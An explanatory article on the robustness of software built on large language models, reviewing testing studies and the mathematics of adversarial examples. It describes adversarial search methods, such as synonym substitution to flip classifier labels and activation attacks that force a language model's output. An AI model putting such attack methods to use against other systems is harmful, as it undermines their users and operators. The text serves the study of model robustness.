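# Why small input changes alter the output of software built on large language models

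## What robustness means for software built on language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many programs now use an LLM to make decisions, such as whether a news item is good or bad for a company or whether a forum post is abusive. LLM-based software is a program in which an LLM makes or influences a decision and ordinary code does the rest. Small edits to the input, such as a different word, a typo or an extra space, sometimes change the program's answer even though they do not change the input's meaning. Engineers treat this as a robustness problem. Robustness is the degree to which a program's behaviour stays correct under a specified set of small changes, called perturbations.

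*Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from financial sentiment analysis. ChatGPT labelled a text NEGATIVE with 91% confidence. After the researchers replaced "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions", ChatGPT labelled it POSITIVE with 96% confidence. The researchers hold that the meaning stayed the same. "Hope" is arguably slightly more positive than "want", and "discussions" calmer than "debates", but these differences are hardly large enough to justify reversing the label.

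### From text to answer

A user of such software types only part of what the model receives. The program joins the user's text to a fixed prompt that the developer wrote. For film reviews, Xiao and colleagues used a prompt that tells the model to act as a text classifier and return only a label and confidence scores, to three decimal places, in a set format. The prompt ends with "My first text is:", and the review follows. The model generates these confidence scores as text, so they are not readings of the probabilities inside the network.

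A tokenizer cuts the joined text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. A synonym often swaps one token for another. A typo can change the input more than it appears to, because a missing letter may split a common word from a single token into several less common ones.

The network then looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for every token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and in each layer the vector of one token takes up information from the others. From the last vector, h, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, z_i = w_i · h, where w_i is a learned vector for token i. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

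p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T sets how spread out the token probabilities are. The software takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Ordinary code then extracts the label from the reply.

Suppose a model answers with whichever of two tokens, "negative" or "positive", has the higher score. The margin is the gap between the two scores. If the scores are 4.1 and 3.9, a perturbation that lowers the higher score by 0.3 relative to the other reverses the answer. The same shift would not change the answer if the scores were 9 and 2. A changed answer can therefore result from a large shift inside the network or from a small margin, and one cannot tell which from the answer alone.

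A difference in output can also come from chance. When the software draws tokens at random, the same input may give different answers on two runs. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran each input once in *Brittlebench*, so they treat their estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound. A single pair of replies, like the one in the "want" and "hope" example, cannot show whether the wording or chance caused the difference.

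### What counts as a failure

*Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, uses the 2010 ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of robustness, which is the degree to which a system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". This definition fits LLMs awkwardly because they accept any string, and a prompt remains valid when "want" is changed to "hope". A usable definition has to specify which input changes should make no difference.

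Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ABFS*, write the input as I = [P; x], the fixed prompt P followed by the user's text x. Let f(I) be the output of the software, C(I) the set of permitted perturbed versions of the input, and y(I) the right answer. A version I' from C(I) exposes a failure when

f(I') ≠ f(I) although y(I') = y(I).

Because P is part of I, a reworded instruction counts as much as a reworded review.

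The second condition, that the right answer stays the same, is easy to violate. The formula in the ABFS paper defines the goal as the smallest change that gives f(I') ≠ f(I), and relies on the rules behind C(I) to keep the right answer the same. Xiao and colleagues skip common function words, limit the share of words that may change, and use a dictionary of synonyms to protect the meaning. Their opening example shows how this can go wrong. In a report of rising stock markets "boosting investor optimism", the perturbed version replaces "boosting" with "dampening", and ChatGPT o1-preview changes its answer from positive to negative. A careful human reader might do the same, so it is doubtful that the software failed. Xiao and colleagues concede that the kinds of edit in this example work against the aim of preserving the meaning.

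Romanou and colleagues set a more explicit standard, under which a perturbation preserves meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to answer it. An LLM judge checked samples of every type of perturbation, and three human experts also checked the riskiest types, such as typos and deleted words. All crucial information survived in 99.8% of the judged cases. The standard allows changes in tone, so it suits quiz questions better than sentiment classification, where tone can affect the correct label.

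Robustness can also depend on whether f stands for the model alone or the whole program. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a study of format robustness in document workflows, cites research in which a system's behaviour depends on the order of its steps, its calls to other tools and its handling of context as well as on the model. If the model's answer changes from "negative" to "Negative.", the change has no effect when the program's code treats the two alike, but the added full stop causes a fault when the code requires an exact format.

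C(I) specifies which changes count but not how a tester chooses among them, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A tester picks random perturbations, such as swapping two letters at a random position, without regard to the model, and uses many of them to estimate how often the answer changes. Natural perturbations are those people produce in ordinary use, such as typos, a colleague's rewording, or a table pasted in a different layout. An adversarial perturbation comes from a search that tries versions until one makes the model fail, so it shows the worst case.

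The gap between typical and worst-case robustness can be very large. Suppose that one in a thousand permitted versions of an input reverses the answer. A random draw then reverses it 0.1% of the time, but a search that tries 5,000 versions would find at least one reversal with probability 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, if their effects were independent. The word "natural" can obscure whether test cases were drawn at random or found by a search. In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues use it for test cases that read fluently and alter few words, but a search finds those cases, so they are adversarial in origin.

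The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness by the worst case, the perturbation that maximises a sum of three terms: the loss on the original input, the loss on the perturbed input, and the distance between the two results. Adjustable weights on the second and third terms let a tester emphasise performance or consistency, and a system can do well on one but poorly on the other.

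Consistency concerns whether a model's output changes when its input does, while performance concerns whether the output is wrong. If rewording 100 questions turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed. Accuracy also stays the same when a model replaces one wrong answer with another, an objection that *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) repeats from earlier work. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes a measure that detects such changes, called output consistency, which is the share of inputs for which the model gives identical predictions across differently worded prompts.

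Measures of this kind are practical because a tester can compare two outputs without knowing the right answer. *LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that uses this approach, known as metamorphic testing, and needs no labelled data. However, a model that answers "negative" to every input gets a perfect score on these measures.

A changed output may still be correct. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports tests of seven LLMs on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from scoring rules that rejected correct answers phrased in unexpected ways. It shrank substantially when another LLM judged the answers by meaning.

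Romanou and colleagues separate hard questions from unstable ones. They score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, under every wording, and split the variance of the scores:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part reflects difficulty and the second reflects wording. A question that the model gets right under eight wordings out of ten has a within-question variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A question that it always gets wrong has a within-question variance of zero, however hard it is. The formula uses only correctness, so a switch between two wrong answers does not add to the variance either.

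### The claim about high dimension

Software-testing papers often explain the effect of small input changes by pointing to the high dimension of the spaces in which LLMs represent their input. In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues write that LLMs "function within a high-dimensional feature space", meaning the space of vectors by which a network represents its input. They add that LLMs are susceptible to the overall input, and that the two together make the software vulnerable to perturbations. In *BASFuzz*, Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) write that high-dimensional embedding spaces and the reliance on prompts make LLMs "extremely sensitive to the overall input". They also write that having orders of magnitude more parameters than traditional networks, along with more complex training data, "amplifies their sensitivity to input details".

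These sentences are weakly supported. For the first, the ABFS paper cites a study of content poisoning in LLM applications and a study of whether models can separate instructions from data. The BASFuzz paper cites a software framework for evaluating LLMs and an earlier paper by the same group, which introduced the AORTA testing framework and is the source of the "want" and "hope" example. None of the four is about the dimension of feature spaces.

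The AORTA paper states both that slight perturbations are likely to change an LLM's output significantly and that training on vast and diverse data gives LLMs "higher tolerance to minor input perturbations". Xiao and colleagues use the second claim to explain why testing methods built for older networks work less well on LLMs. The later papers contain the same tension, and each has a passage that credits LLMs with more robustness or resilience than older networks.

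A model can tolerate more than its predecessors did and still fail often, so "sensitive" and "more tolerant" may both be true. But LLMs cannot be both more and less sensitive than older networks to the same perturbations on the same measure. The claim of greater sensitivity combines an observation (LLM-based software is sensitive), a comparison (it is more sensitive than older networks) and an explanation (this is because of dimension and size). Evidence for the observation does not by itself support the comparison or the explanation.

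The papers call the older networks "traditional DNNs", for deep neural networks, although an LLM is a deep neural network too. The label covers smaller networks trained for one task: convolutional networks, which slide small filters along a sentence; LSTMs, which read it word by word and keep a memory of earlier words; and fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier systems had a separate structure for each task and adjusted all their parameters to it, whereas LLMs take every task as a prompt and produce every answer as generated text.

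BERT fits awkwardly on the older side of that line because it is a transformer, like today's LLMs, and it too learned from a large body of general text before being tuned for a task. A fine-tuned BERT classifier differs from an LLM such as Llama 2 in size and training data. It also reads context on both sides of a word and gives one score per label, whereas Llama 2 uses only the preceding context and writes a reply. When the two react differently to a synonym, dimension is one of several possible explanations.

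### Four quantities behind one word

"High-dimensional" also runs together at least four quantities that need not grow together.

If each of 20 words in a sentence has four acceptable synonyms, the sentence has 5^20 possible versions, about 95 trillion. Xiao and colleagues are counting these versions when they write in the AORTA paper that the feature space grows exponentially with the number of replaced words. Replacing words does not lengthen the vectors inside the model. In one sentence of the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues likewise move from an embedding space to the billions of ways to vary a short text. Those billions follow from the language and the editing rules, so the same text under the same rules has as many versions for BERT as for the largest LLM. An LLM's prompt does add words that a tester may alter, but that comes from how people use the model.

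Vector width, or ambient dimension, is how many numbers the network keeps for each token. The base version of BERT keeps 768, and Llama 2 70B keeps 8,192.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which those vectors vary. A point on a curved wire in a room has three coordinates, but one number, its distance along the wire, is enough to locate it. Similarly, vectors with 8,192 entries may occupy a region with far fewer dimensions, and only measurement can show how many.

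Parameter count is the number of adjustable weights a network uses to transform vectors. It is distinct from the width of those vectors, since adding layers increases the parameter count without changing the width. BERT's base version has about 110 million parameters and Llama 2 70B has about 70 billion, which is more than 600 times as many, while its vectors are about 11 times as wide.

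## Mathematical arguments about high dimension

Most of the mathematics behind the claim about high dimension comes from research on image classifiers. In that field, an adversarial example is a misclassified image that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. An argument that holds for images may fail for text because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts.

### Many small changes that add up

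Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a single weighted sum of n inputs:

S = w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n

Suppose that each input may change by at most e. An attacker who knows the weights adds e to each input with a positive weight and subtracts e from each input with a negative weight. Every change then increases the weighted sum S, by e·(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) in total. If every weight has size 1, the increase is n·e.

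Now suppose a coin toss decides, for each input, whether to add or subtract e. The average shift is then zero. Each term has a variance of e², and the variances of independent terms add, so the shift has a variance of n·e² and a standard deviation of e·√n.

With n = 4,096 inputs and e = 0.01, the chosen change shifts S by about 41, while a random change typically shifts it by 0.64. If the margin is 5, the chosen shift is about eight times the margin. A random change would have to shift S by almost eight standard deviations to reach the margin, which practically never happens. With only 16 inputs, the shifts would be 0.16 and 0.04, both too small to reach the margin. The ratio of the chosen shift to the typical random shift is √n, so it rises from 4 with 16 inputs to 64 with 4,096.

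High dimension therefore makes adversarial perturbations powerful, while letting the effects of random ones mostly cancel out. This argument is a strong explanation of why a search can find failures. It does not explain why an ordinary typo would change an answer, and if anything it suggests that a typo would not.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to design an attack. Their method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel in its error-increasing direction by the same small amount. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, shifts of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 raised one type of network's error rate to 89.4%. Training on images altered in this way cut the rate to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size evidently did little to prepare the network for the attack, since the error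 rate was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

The example with weights of size 1 overstates how fast the effect grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that engineers normally start training with weights of size about 1/√n, so that sums do not grow with the number of inputs. The chosen shift is then e·√n and the random shift is e. For 4,096 inputs, these are 0.64 and 0.01. The ratio is still 64, but the random shift no longer grows with dimension.

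Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for a broad class of untrained networks, including convolutional ones. They then tested trained networks on small photographs, enlarged from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, and found that vulnerability still grew with √n. Stronger training against attacks slowed the growth and eventually removed it, so the growth does not follow from having many inputs alone. The proof does not cover networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and appear throughout LLMs.

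Another condition for random changes to cancel is that their average effect is zero. This is true in a weighted sum but need not be in a network. For example, some units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If such a unit's input is 0 and a coin toss moves it to 0.1 or −0.1, the output is 0.1 or 0, which averages 0.05. Small systematic shifts like this add up in proportion to the number of inputs, n. If each of 4,096 inputs contributed a shift of 0.001, the total would be 4.1, more than six times the 0.64 from random changes.

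Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive a bound with both parts. For m inputs, with probability at least 1 − φ, a random perturbation shifts an output by less than

C + c·γ·√(2n·ln(2m/φ))

Here C limits the average shift, c is the largest change to any one coordinate, and γ limits how steeply the output can respond. The second term contains the familiar √n. When Zhou and colleagues examined an LLM's internal features, the average shift was nonzero for a large proportion of them. Such a shift can let harmless typos alter the output even without an attacker. But C depends on how the network responds to perturbations, and the bound does not tie it to n.

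### Concentration of measure

A more general argument uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. When points are spread evenly over such a space, almost all of them lie close to any region that fills half of it.

A sphere of radius 1 shows the effect. On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere plus a strip of width 0.1 south of the equator covers about 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 4,096 dimensions, the same hemisphere and strip leave less than a billionth of the surface uncovered. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with 4,096 of them a typical coordinate is only about 1/64. Nearly every point is therefore close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. In general the share left uncovered by a strip of width r is at most

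√(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)·r²/2)

If a region covers half the surface of a sphere, the points within distance r of it cover at least as much of the surface as the points within r of a hemisphere. If a classifier labels no more than half of a high-dimensional sphere "cat", then almost every point with that label is a short step from a different label, whatever the shape of the boundary.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this idea in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using an artificial task in which a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search still found misclassified points on the inner sphere, on average 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random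 points was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

They also proved that on this task the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy on the inner sphere, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For a network with 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the bound is about 0.10.

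The proof depends on the data being spread evenly over a sphere and on the classifier making some errors. High dimension then means that even a tiny error rate puts errors close to correctly classified points, but it does not force the classifier to make errors. A classifier that measured a point's distance from the centre would make none on either sphere, in any number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues reached an error-free solution of this kind with a simpler network and unlimited training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that gives a nearly perfect classifier even under attack.

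Gilmer and colleagues found that the bound does not hold for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a much more robust network.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They treat an input as a point in a cube whose n coordinates each run from 0 to 1, like the brightness of pixels. Their theorem requires that the classifier assign a class to at most half of the cube, and that the density of the class nowhere exceed a limit U. A class that fills the whole cube evenly has U = 1. For a random member of the class, the probability that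 the classifier already mislabels it, or mislabels some point within distance r, is then at least

1 − U·exp(−π·r²)/(2π·r)

With U = 1 and r = 2, this probability is above 99.9999%. In a cube with 4,096 coordinates, a step of length 2 changes each coordinate by only about 0.03.

The guarantee is very sensitive to U. If a class fills only a cube with sides of 0.9, its density is 1/0.9^4096, or about 10^187, and the bound guarantees nothing until r reaches almost 12. Real images are much less spread out than this, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

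Shafahi and colleagues used this point to argue against the simplest form of the claim about dimension. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this does not change how robust the best possible classifier can be, after adjusting for the larger size of the image. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The digits had 3,136 dimensions and the photographs had 3,072, but the photograph classifiers were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the complexity of the images.

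Networks they trained in the ordinary way on the enlarged digits did become easier to fool, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with enlarged photographs. Copying pixels adds directions in which an attacker can change the image, and ordinary training does not protect the network against these changes, but the weakness is avoidable.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with real high-resolution images shrunk to several sizes. As resolution rose, the share of the cube that each class took up fell at least exponentially, which breaks the assumption that U is limited. When they put their measurements into the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, the guaranteed probability was below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these images.

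Attacks nevertheless became easier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks and selected the most robust one at each resolution. As images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side, the mean squared change per pixel needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time fell about 6-fold on photographs of food and more than 20-fold on a task of identifying which image generator had made a picture. The number of pixels rose 39-fold, so under the √n rule the squared change per pixel should have fallen 39-fold too. The smaller drop is consistent with the finding that training against attacks weakens the effect of dimension. The researchers leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

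### Classifiers that withstand noise and fail under attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, studied random and adversarial changes to the same images. Their basic theorem concerns a point at distance r from a flat boundary between two labels. An attacker needs a step just longer than r, straight at the boundary. If one instead picks a random point within a larger distance R, the probability that it lies on the other side is at most

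½·(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the probability is below 10^−190 even when R is twice r. Someone who tested such a classifier with random noise would conclude that it was perfectly stable.

The experiments show the same gap. In the median two-class task on CIFAR-10, an attack could change the label of about 90% of the test images. Sutton and colleagues then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images. With perturbations up to twice as long as the successful attack, only 0.17% of the images changed label even once. At five times the length the share was 2.6%, and at ten times it was 41%. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, attacks against ResNet50, a standard network, succeeded on 94% of images. Random perturbations ten times as long changed the label of only 2.5% of those images.

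The theorem describes the pattern of failures better than their frequency. For changes five times as long as the attack's, the flat-boundary formula gives a probability below 10^−27 per attempt, which is far too low to explain a share of 2.6% after 2,000 attempts. Either the real boundaries curve towards the image, or the attack missed failures closer to it.

Sutton and colleagues show that the gap between noise and attack depends on a reasonable margin, a condition that matters for LLM-based software. They construct a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. Random perturbations then change the label with a probability that stays above a fixed level, however high the dimension. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) similarly states that small attacks on a weighted sum are possible when the score S is small compared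 with the length of the weight vector.

High dimension alone would therefore not easily explain frequent failures under random, harmless changes. Small margins, or the systematic shifts that Zhou and colleagues describe, would explain them more directly.

### From pixels to words

The theorems about cubes and spheres assume that an attacker can move a point in any direction by any amount. But changing "want" to "hope" in a text swaps one fixed vector for another. The attacker cannot adjust the vector's 4,096 or 8,192 entries individually, and the new vector need not be close to the old one.

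The attacker can choose which words to replace and what to replace them with. Suppose a text has ten replaceable words, each replacement can move the score up or down by 0.1, and the effects add up. A well-chosen set of replacements moves the score by 1.0, while a random set typically moves it by 0.1·√10, or about 0.32. The linear argument still works, but n is now the number of replaceable words. The chosen set moves the score about 3 times as far as a random one, compared with 64 times for free control over 4,096 coordinates.

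Among the theorems, the closest match to word replacement is one that Shafahi and colleagues prove for attacks that change only a few coordinates, by any amount. An attacker who may change k of n coordinates succeeds, or finds the input already misclassified, with probability at least

1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n)

If one treats each word of a 100-word text as a coordinate and sets U = 1, which assumes that every string of words is equally likely, changing 20 words succeeds at least 96% of the time. But if only one word in ten fits at each position, U is at least 10^100, and the formula gives no guarantee even when the attacker replaces the whole text. The theorem also allows replacements that reverse the meaning, so some of the "failures" it counts would be correct answers to a different text.

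Data of low intrinsic dimension cause a related problem. If the inputs lie on a thin surface inside the cube, their density is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the surface with a little random noise. The theorem then applies in principle, but the density may still be too high for the guarantee to be useful.

The result of the linear argument depends on whether a perturbation can leave the surface on which the data lie. If it can, an attacker can use all n directions, even if the data vary along only a few of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, trace the weakness of image classifiers to extra directions of this kind. If a rewording instead moves the representation only along the directions in which the data vary, the result depends on the number of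 those directions. Researchers have measured 4 to 5 such dimensions in some language-model tasks, and at that number a chosen change would have only about twice the effect of a random one.

### Sixty million rewordings

Synonym substitutions alone can produce a very large number of versions of a sentence. If ten words can each be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, there are 6^10 versions, or about 60 million. An eleventh such word would raise the number to about 363 million.

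These versions are also candidate inputs, and they do not add dimensions to the vectors inside the network. Not all of them are valid test cases, because ten synonyms that are each harmless alone may together change what a sentence means.

The chance that a random rewording reverses the answer equals the share of possible rewordings that reverse it, however many there are. If a longer sentence had twice as many possible rewordings and twice as many that reverse the answer, the chance would be the same.

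Having more versions to search makes it more likely that at least one reverses the answer, even if users are very unlikely to encounter it by chance. If each of the 60 million versions independently had a one in 100 million chance of reversing the answer, the probability that at least one did so would be about 45%. With a thousand versions, it would be about 0.001%.

A search also doesn't have to try every version. A tester can try each of the 50 single replacements, record how much each lowers the score of the winning answer, and combine the most damaging replacement for each word. These 50 trials are enough to find one of the most damaging combinations if the effects roughly add up, but the search takes more trials or misses some failures if the effects interact strongly.

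### Why more parameters can help

BASFuzz, one of the testing papers behind the claim about dimension, also claims that having more parameters increases sensitivity. A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, suggests the opposite. It concerns a function's Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change. If the input moves by a distance r, the output changes by at most L·r, so when L is small, small perturbations have small effects.

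Bubeck and Sellke ask how small L can be for a model that fits N noisy training examples more closely than the noise warrants. If the inputs have n dimensions and the model has p parameters, then, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors,

L ≥ √(N·n/p)

The proof uses concentration of measure. On high-dimensional data, a function with a small L stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The probability that a given function matches N such labels is at most about exp(−N·n/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about N·n/L², and rearranging gives the bound.

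A million parameters are enough for a model to fit a million examples with 1,000 dimensions each, but its L is then at least about 32. With a billion parameters, L can be as low as about 1. Bubeck and Sellke speculate that robust classifiers for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks people had trained for that purpose had 0.1 to 1 billion.

The theorem allows large models to be smooth but does not guarantee that training will make them so. Higher dimension also makes smoothness harder to achieve here, because n is in the numerator of the formula. Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant n to be closer to the intrinsic dimension of the data than to the number of pixels, and they have proved this for data on certain curved surfaces. Greater width and greater size can therefore have opposite effects, although BASFuzz treats them as two causes of the same weakness.

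The result depends on an assumption about the data called isoperimetry, under which the values of a function with a small L cluster tightly around their average. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and concludes that a smooth fit may need only about as many parameters as training examples. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work has extended such laws from squared error to the losses common in classification. Applying them to LLMs is a further extrapolation, because text is discrete and an LLM that trains on far more tokens than it has parameters may not fit its data closely enough for the theorem to apply.

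### Too many features for too few dimensions

Another explanation is that networks are vulnerable because their vectors have too few dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "negative opinion" or "past tense", that a network represents as a direction in its vector space. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as only a few features are active at a time.

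Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference between them. If five features share a plane at equal angles, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have an inner product of 0.31. Activating one feature at strength 1 then makes each neighbouring feature appear active at 0.31, even when it is absent from the input.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a network can learn thresholds that suppress small false signals, but that these work only while the total interference stays limited. The linear argument also applies to overlapping features. Suppose 1,000 features each have an inner product of 0.016 with a target feature. If an attacker activates each at strength 0.1, the false signal is 1.6, whereas it would typically be about 0.05 if the signs of the overlaps were random.

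The evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability is strong in very small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes a more controlled test, in which accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of features rose while the number of dimensions stayed fixed. In a model without superposition, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, and changing the label required turning the input into a real member of the other class.

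Those experiments vary superposition and measure robustness. If superposition causes vulnerability in general, training a network to resist attacks should also reduce its superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) starts from this reduction, as its title indicates. The paper distinguishes harmful interference, in which a positive overlap lets false signals corrupt a feature, from overlap in general.

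*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures how many features a network effectively stores per neuron, using a second network that splits the first network's activity into separate features. On simple tasks, networks with plenty of capacity represented more features after training against attacks. A network can apparently gain robustness by adding redundant features as well as by removing overlaps, so the number of features per neuron does not predict vulnerability on its own.

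*Toy Models of Superposition* is tentative about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, and notes that there are compelling explanations that do not involve it. Its results need not contradict those on input dimension, because the linear argument concerns how many inputs an attacker can change, while superposition concerns how much room the network has to keep features apart. A model with wider vectors and the same number of features would have less interference, while a model with more adjustable inputs would give an attacker more to change. An LLM with wider vectors may also store more features, in which case the extra width need not reduce interference.

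## Measurements inside networks

The theorems about high dimension assume conditions that a trained network may not meet, so researchers have measured how many dimensions networks use in practice and how far a change of wording moves their internal vectors. Some of these measurements come from image classifiers and others from language models, and they concern several spaces.

### What a network accepts as a cat

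Salvatore and colleagues studied the full set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For cats, it contains every image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for which

p(cat | x) > 0.9

The set contains photographs of cats and any other pattern of pixels that the network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues collected samples by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passed 0.9.

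They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy. One of their estimates, the participation ratio, uses the samples' principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the samples vary along them. If the variances along these directions are λ_1, λ_2 and so on, the ratio is

d = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Samples that vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the rest have d = 10. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, d is close to 1.

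The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's classes occupied more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. Samples from these networks' classes look like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, matched a caption of random letters with a set of images as high-dimensional as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

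If the "cat" set extends through nearly all of image space, a photograph of a dog probably lies close to some member of it, and an attacker needs only a short step. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions at a random place in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the image keeps that whole difference. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid's size makes up for some or all of it.

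For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072, and the radii that Salvatore and colleagues chose give an R of about 19.3. A 20-dimensional ellipsoid is then at a squared distance of about 509 from a random image, almost as far as a second random image, at 512. With all 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives a squared distance of about 11, although the paper's text gives about 50.

Size matters as much as dimension in this formula. An ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions but an R of 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, so a set can have full dimension and still be far away. The example also explains the trend better than it explains the actual distances, because a standard attack on CIFAR-10 may shift each pixel by up to 8/255, a squared distance of at most about 3.

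Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their accuracy under attack. More robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random images to the manifold rose from near zero to about 600. Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs. Individual networks varied around this trend. One that classified 43% of images correctly under attack had a ratio of 1,397 for dogs but 3,016 for frogs, close to the maximum.

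This is a correlation, and training against attacks could change both quantities without one causing the other. The 0.9 threshold also affects the comparison. Standard networks often classify ordinary test images with a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks have a confidence of only 60% to 70% on the images they classify correctly. The threshold therefore selects only inputs on which a robust network is unusually confident, and this alone might lower the dimension of the set.

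All these results concern image models. Salvatore and colleagues leave language to future work, but they expect that, for any given token, exponentially many strings of gibberish would lead a language model to predict it next. Such strings would be useful to an attacker who can type anything, but they matter less for a typo, which leaves nearly all of the text unchanged.

### Control through a single vector

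*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) describes an early experiment that measured how much control language models' internal vectors give an attacker. The models had 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

Fort gave each model a string of random tokens and altered the vectors of the first few, just before they entered the first layer. A search then looked for an alteration that would make the model continue with a random string of Fort's choosing. The longest string that the search could force half of the time, t_max, was proportional to the number of tokens a whose vectors it could alter:

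t_max = κ·a

For the model Pythia 1.4B, κ was about 128, so changing one token's vector could determine more than 100 tokens of output.

Fort explains this by counting bits. A vector in that model has 2,048 entries of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a vector has enough bits to specify about 2,100 tokens. The attack controlled 128 tokens, so it used about 16 bits of input for each bit of output. Across five Pythia models of different sizes, this ratio stayed between 15 and 25.

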